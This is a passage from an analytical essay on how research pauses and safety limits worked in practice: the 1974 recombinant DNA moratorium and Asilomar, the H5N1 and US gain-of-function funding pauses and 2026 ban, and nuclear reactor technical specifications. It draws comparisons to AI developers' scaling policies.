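The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that the moratorium was "universally observed". Berg and Singer (1995) had already used the same phrase in *The recombinant DNA controversy*. Maxine Singer, a biochemist, had co-written the 1973 request to the Academy and helped organise the 1975 meeting, so both authors were vouching for their own effort. Neither account offers a survey of laboratories or any other check on compliance, and the letter had not set one up. The Library's sentence is best treated as a repetition of Berg and Singer's, since much of the surrounding wording also matches theirs.

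A letter from the time gives some evidence that the pause held. In November 1974 Irving Crawford, a microbiologist at the Scripps Clinic, told Berg that his committee's efforts had been "resoundingly, perhaps embarrassingly successful", though Crawford was writing mainly about how thoroughly the committee had alerted scientists to the hazard. Distillations also describes research around the world as on hold, officially or unofficially, until the meeting. None of these accounts mentions a breach. It is quite plausible that nobody did a Type 1 or Type 2 experiment in those seven months, but the evidence shows only that nobody reported one.

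David Baltimore is the clearest example of a signer who stopped work because of the letter. He set aside polio studies that used the new technique, which were Type 2 work because polio is an animal virus. Berg had stopped his most contentious experiment nearly three years earlier. The letter made that private decision public, which would have made it harder to reverse.

It is harder to tell whether Cohen and Boyer stopped any experiments. Type 1 described much the kind of experiment that had made their names, but they had already done and published that work by July 1974, so the letter could stop only follow-up experiments. They may well have given some up, but Yi, who follows both men closely through these months, doesn't mention any that either cancelled.

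Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, made the most explicit promise to stop, though he hadn't signed the letter. A month after it appeared, he sent the signers a 16-page memorandum and distributed hundreds of copies to other biologists. In it, he pledged to cease the Type 1 experiments that he was "currently engaged in" and not to begin any of Type 2. In their closing appeal, the signers had asked scientists only "not to initiate" such experiments, so Curtiss arguably went further than that. His case fits Seip's remark about binding other people, although Curtiss made his pledge voluntarily.

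### The patent application

Commercial plans went ahead during the moratorium. In May 1974 Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read in the *New York Times* about the frog experiment and the prospect of bacteria that made insulin. He persuaded a hesitant Cohen that the university should seek a patent. Cohen submitted an invention disclosure on 24 June, a month before the letter came out. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques of recombinant DNA that November, shortly before the filing deadline and while the moratorium was in force.

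The patent application didn't breach the letter, which dealt only with experiments, but it gave two of the signers a commercial interest in the technique while they were asking other people to hold back. In February 1975 Reimers told a Stanford administrator that scientists might question the university's motives for filing while advising everyone else to "go slow". Stanford's lawyer gave an assurance that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims to be inventors. Berg knew about the dispute before the 1975 meeting, though most of the other scientists who attended didn't, and he worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety.

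Yi calls the moratorium's intention laudable, but argues that the moratorium failed to address these commercial motives and demanded sacrifices from pioneers such as Mertz. He is one of several historians who disagree with the heroic account, in which scientists selflessly stopped until they knew more. Others have criticised the organisers of the 1975 meeting for treating the danger as a technical matter and leaving out the people the technology might affect. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control the research, but didn't. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, sent the meeting an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. The meeting never formally discussed the letter. These critics have a strong case about who got to decide,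 but Baltimore's polio work did stop.

### How Asilomar ended the halt

About 150 scientists, most of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. On the second day, Watson called for ending the moratorium without adopting the strict categories a working group had just proposed. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

Berg and Singer later acknowledged that the meeting had few data on which to base a scientifically defensible judgment. Some of the missing evidence could come only from the experiments that the moratorium had stopped. The meeting instead produced a way to work without that evidence. Besides physical containment in a secure laboratory, Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted biological containment, which meant using bacteria, plasmids and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory.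 One group stayed up that night designing a safer virus on paper.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained to the scientists how they might be liable for an accident, and predicted that the government would step in. The organisers then worked through the night on a statement that matched each class of experiment to a level of containment and kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. In the morning Brenner asked for a vote on the proposition "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over," which passed overwhelmingly. Only four or five people voted against the full statement at noon, but they included Watson and Cohen, two of the eleven people who had called for the halt. Cohen protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording.

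Neither of the letter's conditions for ending the halt had clearly been met. Scientists were still largely guessing at the hazards, and most of the safer organisms had not yet been built. The halt ended because the meeting took place and the participants could agree on something. Still, their statement made the riskier experiments wait for better containment, which is roughly the rule AI developers later wrote into their scaling policies.

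### From a request to a condition of funding

The day after the meeting, a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976. They set four levels of physical containment. P1 was ordinary good practice, P3 required negative air pressure throughout the laboratory, and P4 required the airlocks and exit showers used for the most dangerous known germs. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a weakened strain of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required researchers to confirm that strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

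The guidelines changed who judged and who could punish. Researchers had to use a plasmid that NIH had certified, and NIH could withhold money from anyone who didn't comply. That was a serious threat because NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. Critics pointed out at the time that it had much less power over companies working with private money.

In the summer of 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council voted for a three-month moratorium. Harvard's scientists had not set this moratorium and could not end it themselves. During the halt, a board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, examined the risks. The city later put the NIH guidelines into local law.

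### The uncertified plasmid at UCSF

Complying became harder once biologists were racing to clone the insulin gene. The competitors included Walter Gilbert at Harvard, Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, and Genentech, the company that Boyer had co-founded in April 1976. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, began trying to clone the rat insulin gene with pBR322, a plasmid from Boyer's laboratory. An NIH committee had recommended approving the plasmid, but the NIH director hadn't yet certified it.

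Yi describes this as a mistake, saying that Ullrich took "approved" to mean he could go ahead. That could explain the work only until 4 February, when the laboratory's staff learned at a meeting that pBR322 still lacked certification, according to the university's biosafety committee. They kept working with the clones into March, and the committee found "no satisfactory explanation" for this. Lawyers reminded Ullrich of that finding when they cross-examined him in *In re Recombinant DNA Technology Patent and Contract Litigation* (US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, 1995). He said he didn't recall the February meeting. The lawyers also produced a memorandum by Goodman and his colleague William Rutter, who had decided to keep the cloned DNA and continue sequencing it, but to wait for certification before doing more cloning. They reasoned that any hypothetical danger wasn't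 in the DNA itself.

The laboratory eventually destroyed the clones. It started again in April with pMB9, a certified plasmid, and the university applied for a patent in May. The trial judge found that the researchers had knowingly used pBR322 to save time and had misreported it as pMB9 in the patent application. The university disputed this. On appeal, the Federal Circuit wrote in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997) that pBR322 "appears to have been used", but ruled that neither the wrong name nor the breach of NIH's guidelines would have mattered to a patent examiner. It still held the insulin claims invalid because the patent described the invention inadequately.

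No signer ran these experiments, and the moratorium had been over for two years, so the case is evidence only about the rules that followed. Those rules required much less than the moratorium had. Goodman's laboratory could have complied by waiting for a certificate or using another plasmid, but it didn't stop promptly. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory around this time wrote that, among the young scientists there, "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Boyer found a lawful way around them. Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and the guidelines didn't cover synthetic genes. One of the scientists who made the gene later said that the controversy had influenced the change of plan.

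### Why so many scientists went along in 1974

G, the gain from carrying on, was small during the moratorium because the halt lasted seven months, did not cover the cloning of animal genes, and allowed a scientist who observed it to expect that rivals would too. G was larger by 1977, when the first laboratory to clone insulin stood to win a valuable patent as well as scientific credit, and a few weeks could decide which laboratory was first.

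R, the loss from breaking the promise, was probably large in 1974. According to the letter, only "several groups" were planning this work. They relied on one another for materials. Boyer's laboratory supplied the key cutting enzyme, and Cohen's plasmid was much in demand, so it was hard to start a forbidden experiment without somebody hearing about it. Scientists also had to publish to get any credit, and publishing a Type 2 experiment would have meant admitting to it. The field soon grew too large for this kind of supervision, and by January 1980 NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects.

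Scientists also depended on grants, though this better explains why they followed the guidelines than why they followed the letter, because NIH had no rule to enforce until February 1975. But NIH relied on other scientists to assess applications, so anyone who openly defied the moratorium might have had their next application reviewed by one of its supporters. Publication was a weaker check at UCSF, because the laboratory could repeat the work with a certified plasmid and publish that, keeping whatever it had learned from the first attempt. AI companies are also few in number, but they don't review each other's funding, and they can sell a model without publishing how they made it.

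By the time of Asilomar, Watson thought himself a "jackass" for signing the letter, and he later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" of which scientists should be ashamed. His annoyance is modest evidence that the moratorium hindered someone's work. Asked on television in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, Berg said that it had been right "in that time and place" but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again.

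Berg grew prouder of it with age. In 1995 he and Singer argued that scientists had benefited from their candour and caution, including by avoiding restrictive national legislation. Congress had considered 16 bills by 1978, and Berg had spent much of his time opposing such legislation. Proponents of the legitimization criticism could cite the same outcome, since a short, self-imposed halt had helped scientists keep lawmakers from imposing a longer one.

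## Whom did the pauses on gain-of-function research stop?

Influenza researchers also tried stopping before a government could make them. On 20 January 2012, 39 of them announced a halt to some of their own experiments, partly on the model of the moratorium that followed the Berg letter. The experiments involved H5N1, a bird flu that killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. Most patients had caught it from animals, and it rarely passed between people. But two research groups had made viruses, based wholly or partly on H5N1, that spread between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo, led the other.

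Supporters of such gain-of-function research think it helps health agencies recognise dangerous mutations in nature and prepare vaccines against them. Opponents fear that an enhanced virus will escape from a laboratory, or that somebody will copy the methods used to make it. In December 2011 the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish only the main conclusions of the two studies, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

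### A 60-day halt that lasted a year

For 60 days the signers would do no research that could make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They also agreed not to experiment with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Their letter didn't mention postponing publication, as CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) pointed out, and both papers appeared during the halt. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota with its own news service.)

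Fouchier acknowledged that the organisers were worried a government might stop the work. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said. NIH, which had sponsored both studies, announced the same day that it and other US agencies would also observe the halt. A signer who depended on American grants would therefore have found it hard to continue, regardless of the letter's terms.

Michael Osterholm, CIDRAP's director and a member of the federal board that advised on such research, correctly doubted that 60 days would be long enough. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended continuing the halt until the relevant authorities had clarified the safety and security conditions for further work, and the researchers agreed. This condition was more closely tied to the danger than a fixed date was, but it didn't specify how many countries had to decide.

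By October the organisers wanted to restart the research. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) reported in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that Dutch advisers still considered an enhanced level 3 laboratory adequate, Canada required level 4, the highest, and the United States had yet to publish its conclusions. The three scientists thought it unreasonable to wait for every government.

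On 23 January 2013 they and 37 colleagues ended the halt, which had lasted about six times as long as planned. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that its aims had been met "in some countries" and were close to being met in others. They told scientists not to restart in any country that hadn't yet settled its conditions for the research. That still ruled out work in the United States and US-funded work elsewhere, so some of the signers had to keep waiting.

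In their October article, Fouchier and colleagues wrote that the investigators had agreed to the extension. This is their own account, and no independent check confirms that the signers complied, but nothing in the article or in the letter that ended the halt suggests a breach. The researchers also wrote that they wanted to find more of the mutations that help H5N1 adapt to mammals, see how easily other strains could adapt, and test transmission in other animals, such as guinea pigs. This is decent evidence that the halt constrained them by delaying work they would otherwise have done. It did not affect the two studies that had started the argument, because both groups had already finished them.

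### Withholding money and asking nicely

The US government imposed the next halt itself. In June 2014, a safety lapse at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention exposed as many as 75 of its scientists to anthrax. A few weeks later, Food and Drug Administration employees found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage, the journalist Jef Akst reported in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. The two lapses led officials to reconsider whether the benefits of some gain-of-function experiments justified the risks, although neither lapse involved such experiments.

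On 17 October the White House announced a funding pause. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) defined its scope as research that "reasonably may be anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them by the respiratory route. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause covered every kind of influenza virus, so it was much wider than the researchers' own halt in 2012. It did not cover computer modelling, work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus, or most testing of viruses found in nature.

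The pause affected scientists differently depending on how the government funded them. Applicants could still apply, but they got no new money for work that fell under the pause. The government stopped work under existing federal contracts but only asked laboratories with grants to pause voluntarily, a distinction it explained in a list of questions and answers that November (U.S. government, 2014). A scientist with unspent grant money could therefore have carried on without breaking any rule. But NIH was also withholding continuation funding, which pays for the later stages of a running grant, so the request would have become compulsory in practice once the money ran out.

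Scientists who had to stop experiments didn't necessarily lose their grants. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, by ASPR, the preparedness office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes two influenza projects that had won funding in 2013 and fell under the pause. The scientists redirected the money within their awards to other research. The projects lost their most contentious experiments for several years, but keeping the money must have made compliance much less painful.

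The pause would end when the government adopted a policy for funding such research. Officials planned for that to take 12 months, but it took 38, and they didn't lose any funding of their own for being late. Nobody outside the government, including the scientists waiting for the policy, could end the pause sooner, whereas the people who had called the earlier halt decided for themselves in the 2013 letter that they had waited long enough.

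### Eighteen letters, seven exemptions

Accounts differ on how many projects the pause stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) says that NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it believed the pause covered. The Research Service's shorter briefing, *Global Pandemics* (2025), counts 18 affected projects and contracts, of which seven later received exemptions, leaving 11 without one. Other accounts put the number of projects at 21.

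The first count of 18 projects was provisional. In November 2014 the U.S. government said these projects "might" include such experiments, and warned that the number could change as NIH talked to the scientists. The figure of 21 may be a later count, though that is a guess. Either way, the safest reading is that NIH first questioned 18 projects, not that 18 stopped for three years.

A project could continue in two ways. A scientist who received a letter had to assess whether the pause applied, then discuss the details of the experiments with NIH. If NIH agreed that an experiment fell outside the definition, the scientist could carry on without an exception. If the pause did cover the experiment, the scientist could request an exception through the official handling the grant or contract. Agency staff would consider whether the work was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national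 security. If they thought it might be, they passed the request to the head of the agency, who had to put any exception in writing.

Officials therefore granted an exception because they judged the work urgent, not because they judged it safe. This policy is defensible, since a government might badly need to know how a new virus behaves during an outbreak. But it means the seven exemptions aren't evidence that officials found the projects less dangerous than they had feared. It is also unclear whether all seven passed the urgency test or whether the total includes some that turned out not to meet the definition.

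NIH sorted new proposals in a similar way. The scientists who scored applications could flag possible gain-of-function work, but NIH told them not to let that affect the score. NIH's own staff then decided whether the proposal met the definition. If it did, they could help the applicant redirect it towards experiments that the pause didn't cover.

### The EcoHealth grant

The best-known dispute about the definition involves a 2014 NIH grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit research organisation, to study the risk of new coronaviruses emerging from bats. Scientists did some of the work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In one experiment, they took spike proteins, which coronaviruses use to attach to a host's cells, from eight coronaviruses and put them into a bat coronavirus called WIV1. The modified viruses could infect human cells.

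Some people argue that the funding pause should have covered this work, and that HHS should later have reviewed it under the rules that replaced the pause. Others reply that the experiment didn't enhance anything, because the original WIV1 could infect human cells too. NIH reportedly took the second view, and told a House subcommittee that the project didn't meet the criteria of either the pause or the later rules. The Congressional Research Service describes both views without endorsing either.

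The reply is weaker than it looks because the pause applied to viruses that might become more harmful or spread better in mammals, and infecting cells in a dish measures neither. Two viruses can both enter human cells while one causes much worse disease. For the same reason, the critics can't prove their case from the cell experiments either. Both arguments also rely on what the experiment found, whereas the rule depended on what someone could reasonably have anticipated before it began. Reasonable people could have disagreed about that, especially as the pause covered "SARS viruses" without explaining how closely related to SARS a bat virus had to be to count.

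(Whether the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory is a separate question. In December 2024 the majority on the House subcommittee concluded that it probably had, while the minority thought a natural origin was still plausible. Neither answer would settle what the 2014 definition covered.)

### Escape by definition

A pause applies only to work that fits its description, so people who want to continue have a reason to conclude, even without dishonesty, that their work doesn't fit. The scientists who understand an experiment best are usually the ones who want to do it, and in 2014 NIH ruled on their answers after having chosen to fund the research. If NIH decided that the pause covered a project, it had to disrupt work it had already judged worthwhile. Otherwise the work continued, and few people outside the agency would ever look at the decision. The EcoHealth grant attracted attention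 only because a pandemic began in Wuhan, where some of the research took place.

A rule that depends on a forecast is especially easy to escape. Under the "reasonably anticipated" standard, an honest scientist can think that a new virus probably won't be more dangerous than its parent. If the scientist is wrong, the dangerous virus already exists. AI developers have a small advantage because they can test a partly trained model instead of predicting what it will do. But they still have to decide what counts as meeting the threshold, as Larkfield's committee did.

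Researchers can sometimes avoid a rule by doing what it was meant to achieve. With NIH's help, one grantee avoided the pause by redesigning an experiment so that it no longer made a more dangerous virus. Genentech's insulin gene is a more awkward case, because the company used a method that the guidelines happened not to cover. It is a much bigger problem if a laboratory changes only the description of an experiment and then runs it as first planned.

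A broader definition closes some of these loopholes, but it also stops harmless work. US officials tried both narrow and broad definitions over the next decade.

### How a proposal went through P3CO review

On 19 December 2017, HHS replaced the pause with a standing review called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). The review applied to work on any pathogen, but only if the result would be an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause significant illness or death. An enhanced one results from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. An experiment that made a mild flu spread faster might have fallen under the 2014 pause, but it wouldn't have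 needed P3CO review if the virus stayed mild.

A proposal first went through NIH's ordinary scientific review. As before, the reviewers could flag it without changing its score. NIH staff then decided whether each proposal they were considering for funding could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If they thought so, they referred it to HHS with an analysis of the risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks.

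At HHS, a multidisciplinary group judged whether the work was acceptable for funding. It considered whether a safer method would answer the same question equally well, and it could ask for changes. The funding agency then made the final decision.

HHS reviewed four projects in this way. Two were the influenza projects whose money had gone to other research during the pause. One was about how H7N9, another bird flu, might start to spread through the air, and the other about how bird flu viruses spread among mammals. NIAID referred both to HHS in 2018. The HHS group found that no safer method would work equally well, and accepted both projects with changes that became conditions of the awards. NIAID released the money in 2019, and its support for both has since ended.

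NIAID referred the other two projects in 2019 and 2024. The first was a proposal from its network of influenza research centres. The HHS group found the part involving enhanced pathogens unacceptable as proposed, and NIH funded the rest. The second project consisted mostly of work on enhanced pathogens. The group rejected it too, and NIAID funded none of it.

These two refusals are the clearest cases in this history of a separate reviewer stopping work that a funder had found scientifically worthwhile. They didn't halt work in progress, since review came before funding, but the applicants presumably meant to do what they had proposed. The reviewer wasn't fully independent of the funder, because NIH is part of HHS.

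But the group could review only the projects referred to it. Two of the four were left over from the pause, so NIH referred just two new ones in more than seven years. Perhaps hardly anyone proposed such experiments, which would be a sensible response to years of controversy. Or perhaps NIH's staff seldom thought that a proposal met the definition, as with the EcoHealth grant. We can't tell which from the four decisions, because the evidence is in proposals that the group never saw. Other federal agencies are even harder to assess. The Congressional Research Service notes that HHS was the only agency to set up such a review and the only one to report funding this kind of work.

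### The policy that lasted a day

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that would have closed some of the gaps. It covered a pathogen made dangerous by an experiment "regardless of its progenitor agent", so a virus would not be exempt just because its parent was harmless. It lowered the required severity from significant illness or death to "moderate to severe disease". It also covered experiments that helped a pathogen evade people's existing immunity. Research institutions and the agencies that funded them would share responsibility for reviewing this work, and NIH told researchers to assess their projects both when they applied and after the work had begun.

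The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That week, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research, and on 7 May NIH withdrew its instructions for applying the policy. NIH also announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would stop accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and intended to suspend ongoing funding.

In June NIH set out what it would do about existing gain-of-function projects. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end its support for such work by foreign organisations in "countries of concern", or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend its support for all other such work. The policy also covered projects and collaborations that NIH wasn't funding. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'* overstated the change by describing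 it as an end to all the funding, when NIH was only suspending the work at American institutions. Grantees had until the end of June to report whether their projects complied.

This halt was much stricter than the one in 2014. NIH suspended grants that were already running instead of asking the scientists to pause. The definition was also broader, covering any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease, whether or not it was on a list of viruses or could start a pandemic.

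NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it isn't what most people had in mind when they worried about a laboratory starting a pandemic. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. If the 2014 pause erred, it was by letting a project like EcoHealth's through, whereas the 2025 suspension stopped some research that hardly anyone had disputed.

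### The 2026 ban and its pause trigger

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright. The government finished it on 20 July 2026 and published it about a week later. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

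The ban covers experiments that meet two tests. First, the experiment is meant to produce one of seven outcomes, does produce one, or carries a substantial risk of doing so. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or evade immunity, changing which hosts it infects, and bringing back an extinct agent. Second, the experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

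The government may still fund an experiment that could lead to such an outcome but doesn't pose a substantial risk of it. A new review body must first advise that the work isn't of the banned kind. The review should normally take no more than 90 days. Officials can request that it finish within 30 days for work that is critical to national security or needed in a declared emergency, if they think the benefits exceed the risks. This exception is narrower than the one in 2014, which let an agency head waive the pause altogether.

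Suppose a biologist wants to breed drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria to learn how resistance arises. The experiment aims at one of the seven outcomes, so the remaining question is whether it could have serious consequences for society. One reviewer might say no, because the bacteria would spread slowly and other drugs would still work. Another might say yes, because an untreatable strain could eventually overwhelm a poor country's hospitals. Under the policy, reviewers should also weigh any contribution to new medicines against the possible harm, which is reasonable but doesn't make their answer easier to predict.

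Scientists who disagree about the research itself have complained about this vagueness. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording will complicate the rules. According to Huxiu, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, sees it as a way of discouraging infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology also considers the categories too broad. Its strategy chief says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer laboratories and training instead.

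The policy also contains a pause trigger. If at any time a federally funded project might meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist in charge must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This helps when a forecast is wrong, because a surprising result can stop an experiment that looked safe in advance. The government wrote the trigger, but the scientist is the first to judge whether it applies, much as an AI developer is.

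But a scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report unexpected results of this kind can lose current funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life sciences money. Each year, the review body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their research wasn't covered. Recipients must accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, wording that refers to the federal law against false claims. In the terms used for Larkfield, the government has set penalties for quiet reinterpretation as well as open defiance. NIH faced no penalty as severe when it decided not to refer a project for P3CO review.

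The penalty also has a drawback, because a scientist who could lose funding for five years has a strong reason to report anything doubtful or to choose a different subject. Gronvall may have this in mind. It's too early to tell how many scientists will do either.

The largest remaining gap in the ban is privately funded research, because the ban covers only federal funding. Institutions that take federal life sciences funding must watch for dangerous work funded by others and report it every year. The government only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, though ignoring this advice could affect their chances of getting federal money later. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that the private sector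 did about a quarter of US research on human pathogens. The ban also leaves out purely computational research, even if it involves designing new biological agents, unless certain foreign organisations or people take part.

### Still waiting at the end of 2026

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the projects that NIH had suspended in 2025 on hold until the agencies had published their own instructions and the review body was in place. NIH could then send each project through the new procedure, which might well end in a refusal.

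The funding agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue instructions. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, includes an NIH notice from 16 November but no instructions for this policy, and it still advised institutions to watch for them. Both *Immediate* and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page described the suspended research as paused.

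The government may not be late under its own policy, which allows 120 days for the instructions in one section and 180 days in another. The longer period runs until mid-January 2027.

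## When have nuclear reactors been made to shut down, and by whose rules?

An American power company can't run a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whereas biologists who lose federal funding can look for private money. The licence includes technical specifications, which are written limits on how the plant may operate. If the plant goes outside one of them, the company has a set time to correct the problem or shut the reactor down. The NRC can also order a shutdown whenever it concludes that a plant is too dangerous to run, even if all the equipment is working. In the 2010s, companies had to shut reactors down at short notice under the written limits about five times a year. Shutdowns ordered by the NRC have been much rarer and much harder to predict.

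### Limits that start a clock

A company applying for a licence proposes its own technical specifications and summarises its reasons for them. It derives the limits from a safety analysis of the plant, and the NRC can add others it thinks appropriate. The rule, section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from 1968, and its current text is in eCFR's *Technical specifications*.

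Some of the limits are safety limits, which cap measurements such as pressure to protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds one, the company must shut it down, tell the NRC and work out what went wrong. It can't restart the reactor without the NRC's authorisation.

Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum equipment and performance that a plant needs to run safely. When a plant doesn't meet one, the company must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the technical specifications permit, until the plant meets the condition again. The rule requires a company applying today to include a limiting condition for any equipment the plant mainly relies on in the accidents it was designed to survive, and for anything else that experience or risk calculations have shown to be significant for public safety. AI developers, by contrast, have chosen for themselves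 which dangers get a threshold.

Suppose that at noon on a Monday, the staff of a reactor at full power discover that both of its containment spray systems are out of order. After a pipe break, these sprays would cool the steam filling the reactor building. If only one had failed, the company would have had some time to repair it. With both out, the standard specifications send the company straight to a default clause called LCO 3.0.3, which sets these deadlines for the commonest type of American reactor:

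| Deadline | What the company must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 pm Monday (1 hour) | Started preparing to shut down |
| 7 pm Monday (7 hours) | Stopped the chain reaction, with the plant still hot |
| 1 am Tuesday (13 hours) | Partly cooled the reactor |
| 1 am Wednesday (37 hours) | Reached cold shutdown |

If the staff repair one of the sprays at ten on Monday night, they can call off the shutdown, because the specifications allow the plant to run for a limited time with the other out of service. The time already used counts against that allowance, according to the NRC's notes on the clause.

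The clause applies regardless of how much danger the fault poses. That is one of the complaints in *Revise LCO 3.0.3* (2021), a draft by the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group that negotiates changes to these rules. The group reviewed the reports that companies filed with the NRC from 2010 to 2020 and found 52 immediate shutdowns required by technical specifications in about 1,000 reactor-years of operation, or roughly one per reactor every 19 years. Reactors commonly ran without a break from one refuelling to the next, so the companies had clearly planned to keep them running. About half of the shutdowns that companies began under LCO 3.0.3 ended before the reactor had shut down.

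### A promise that somebody else holds

A technical specification is an explicit pause trigger, because the company knows before it starts the reactor what will require it to shut down, and how quickly. It's less clear that the company sets the limits itself. It proposes them, but it can start from standard texts that the NRC publishes for each type of reactor, and it won't get a licence if the NRC rejects the result. Seip's remark about binding other people describes the NRC's role quite well. It's fairest to say that the company helped to write the limits that bind it, but had little choice about doing so.

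Schelling pointed out that people who make promises to themselves can also release themselves from those promises. A power company makes its promise to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has its own reasons for enforcing it. The company can't reword a limit in its licence unless the NRC approves an amendment. It can depart from a limit without approval only in an emergency, when it has to act immediately to protect the public.

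The company's staff are still the first to judge whether their equipment works, so the limits depend on honest and regular testing. In 1982 the operator of the Brunswick plant in North Carolina discovered that it had not been doing some required tests of instruments, pumps and valves. NRC inspectors then found more problems, including missed equipment inspections. Some of the violations dated from the startup of the plant's two reactors, about six and eight years earlier, and neither the company nor the NRC had noticed them. *Nuclear Regulation* (1987), a review by Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes the case. By then the NRC had at least one full-time inspector at every plant, but a senior inspector told GAO that it was impossible to determine whether the company complied with every regulation and specification.

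### Waiving a limit

The NRC sometimes promises not to enforce a limit for a short time by issuing a notice of enforcement discretion, which leaves the licence unchanged. Its main reason is that shutting down can be dangerous too. According to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019), a reactor is safest either at full power or in cold shutdown, and moving between the two can add risk. If a company could repair a standby pump in a few hours, rapidly shutting down the plant might make an accident more likely.

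A company can ask for a notice only if it could not reasonably have foreseen the problem and has no time to get a licence amendment. It must also show that keeping the reactor running would cause no net increase in risk, given the precautions it has taken to compensate for the fault. The NRC can refuse even if the company meets these conditions.

One way to measure the extra risk is to take the increase in the estimated yearly frequency of core damage (an accident that ruins the fuel) and multiply it by the time the fault will last:

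extra probability = (frequency with the fault − normal frequency) × duration

If a broken pump adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly frequency and the repair takes three and a half days, about a hundredth of a year, the extra probability is one in a million. That is about the most the industry would consider routine maintenance. The result depends on how accurate the estimates are, but the company has to give the NRC a case the agency can check.

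Waivers have become less common. The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* shows 20 notices in 2003, and 24 in the eleven years from 2015 to 2025. They still aren't rare compared with shutdowns. From 2010 to 2020, the list shows 36 grants, including one extension, while the industry counted 52 immediate shutdowns. These counts can't be combined to calculate the share of shutdowns waived, because a waiver may concern a fault that allowed days for repair, or a plant that had already shut down. The list marks only two refusals, in 2012 and 2013, but companies discuss their problems informally with the NRC first and may never submit weak requests.

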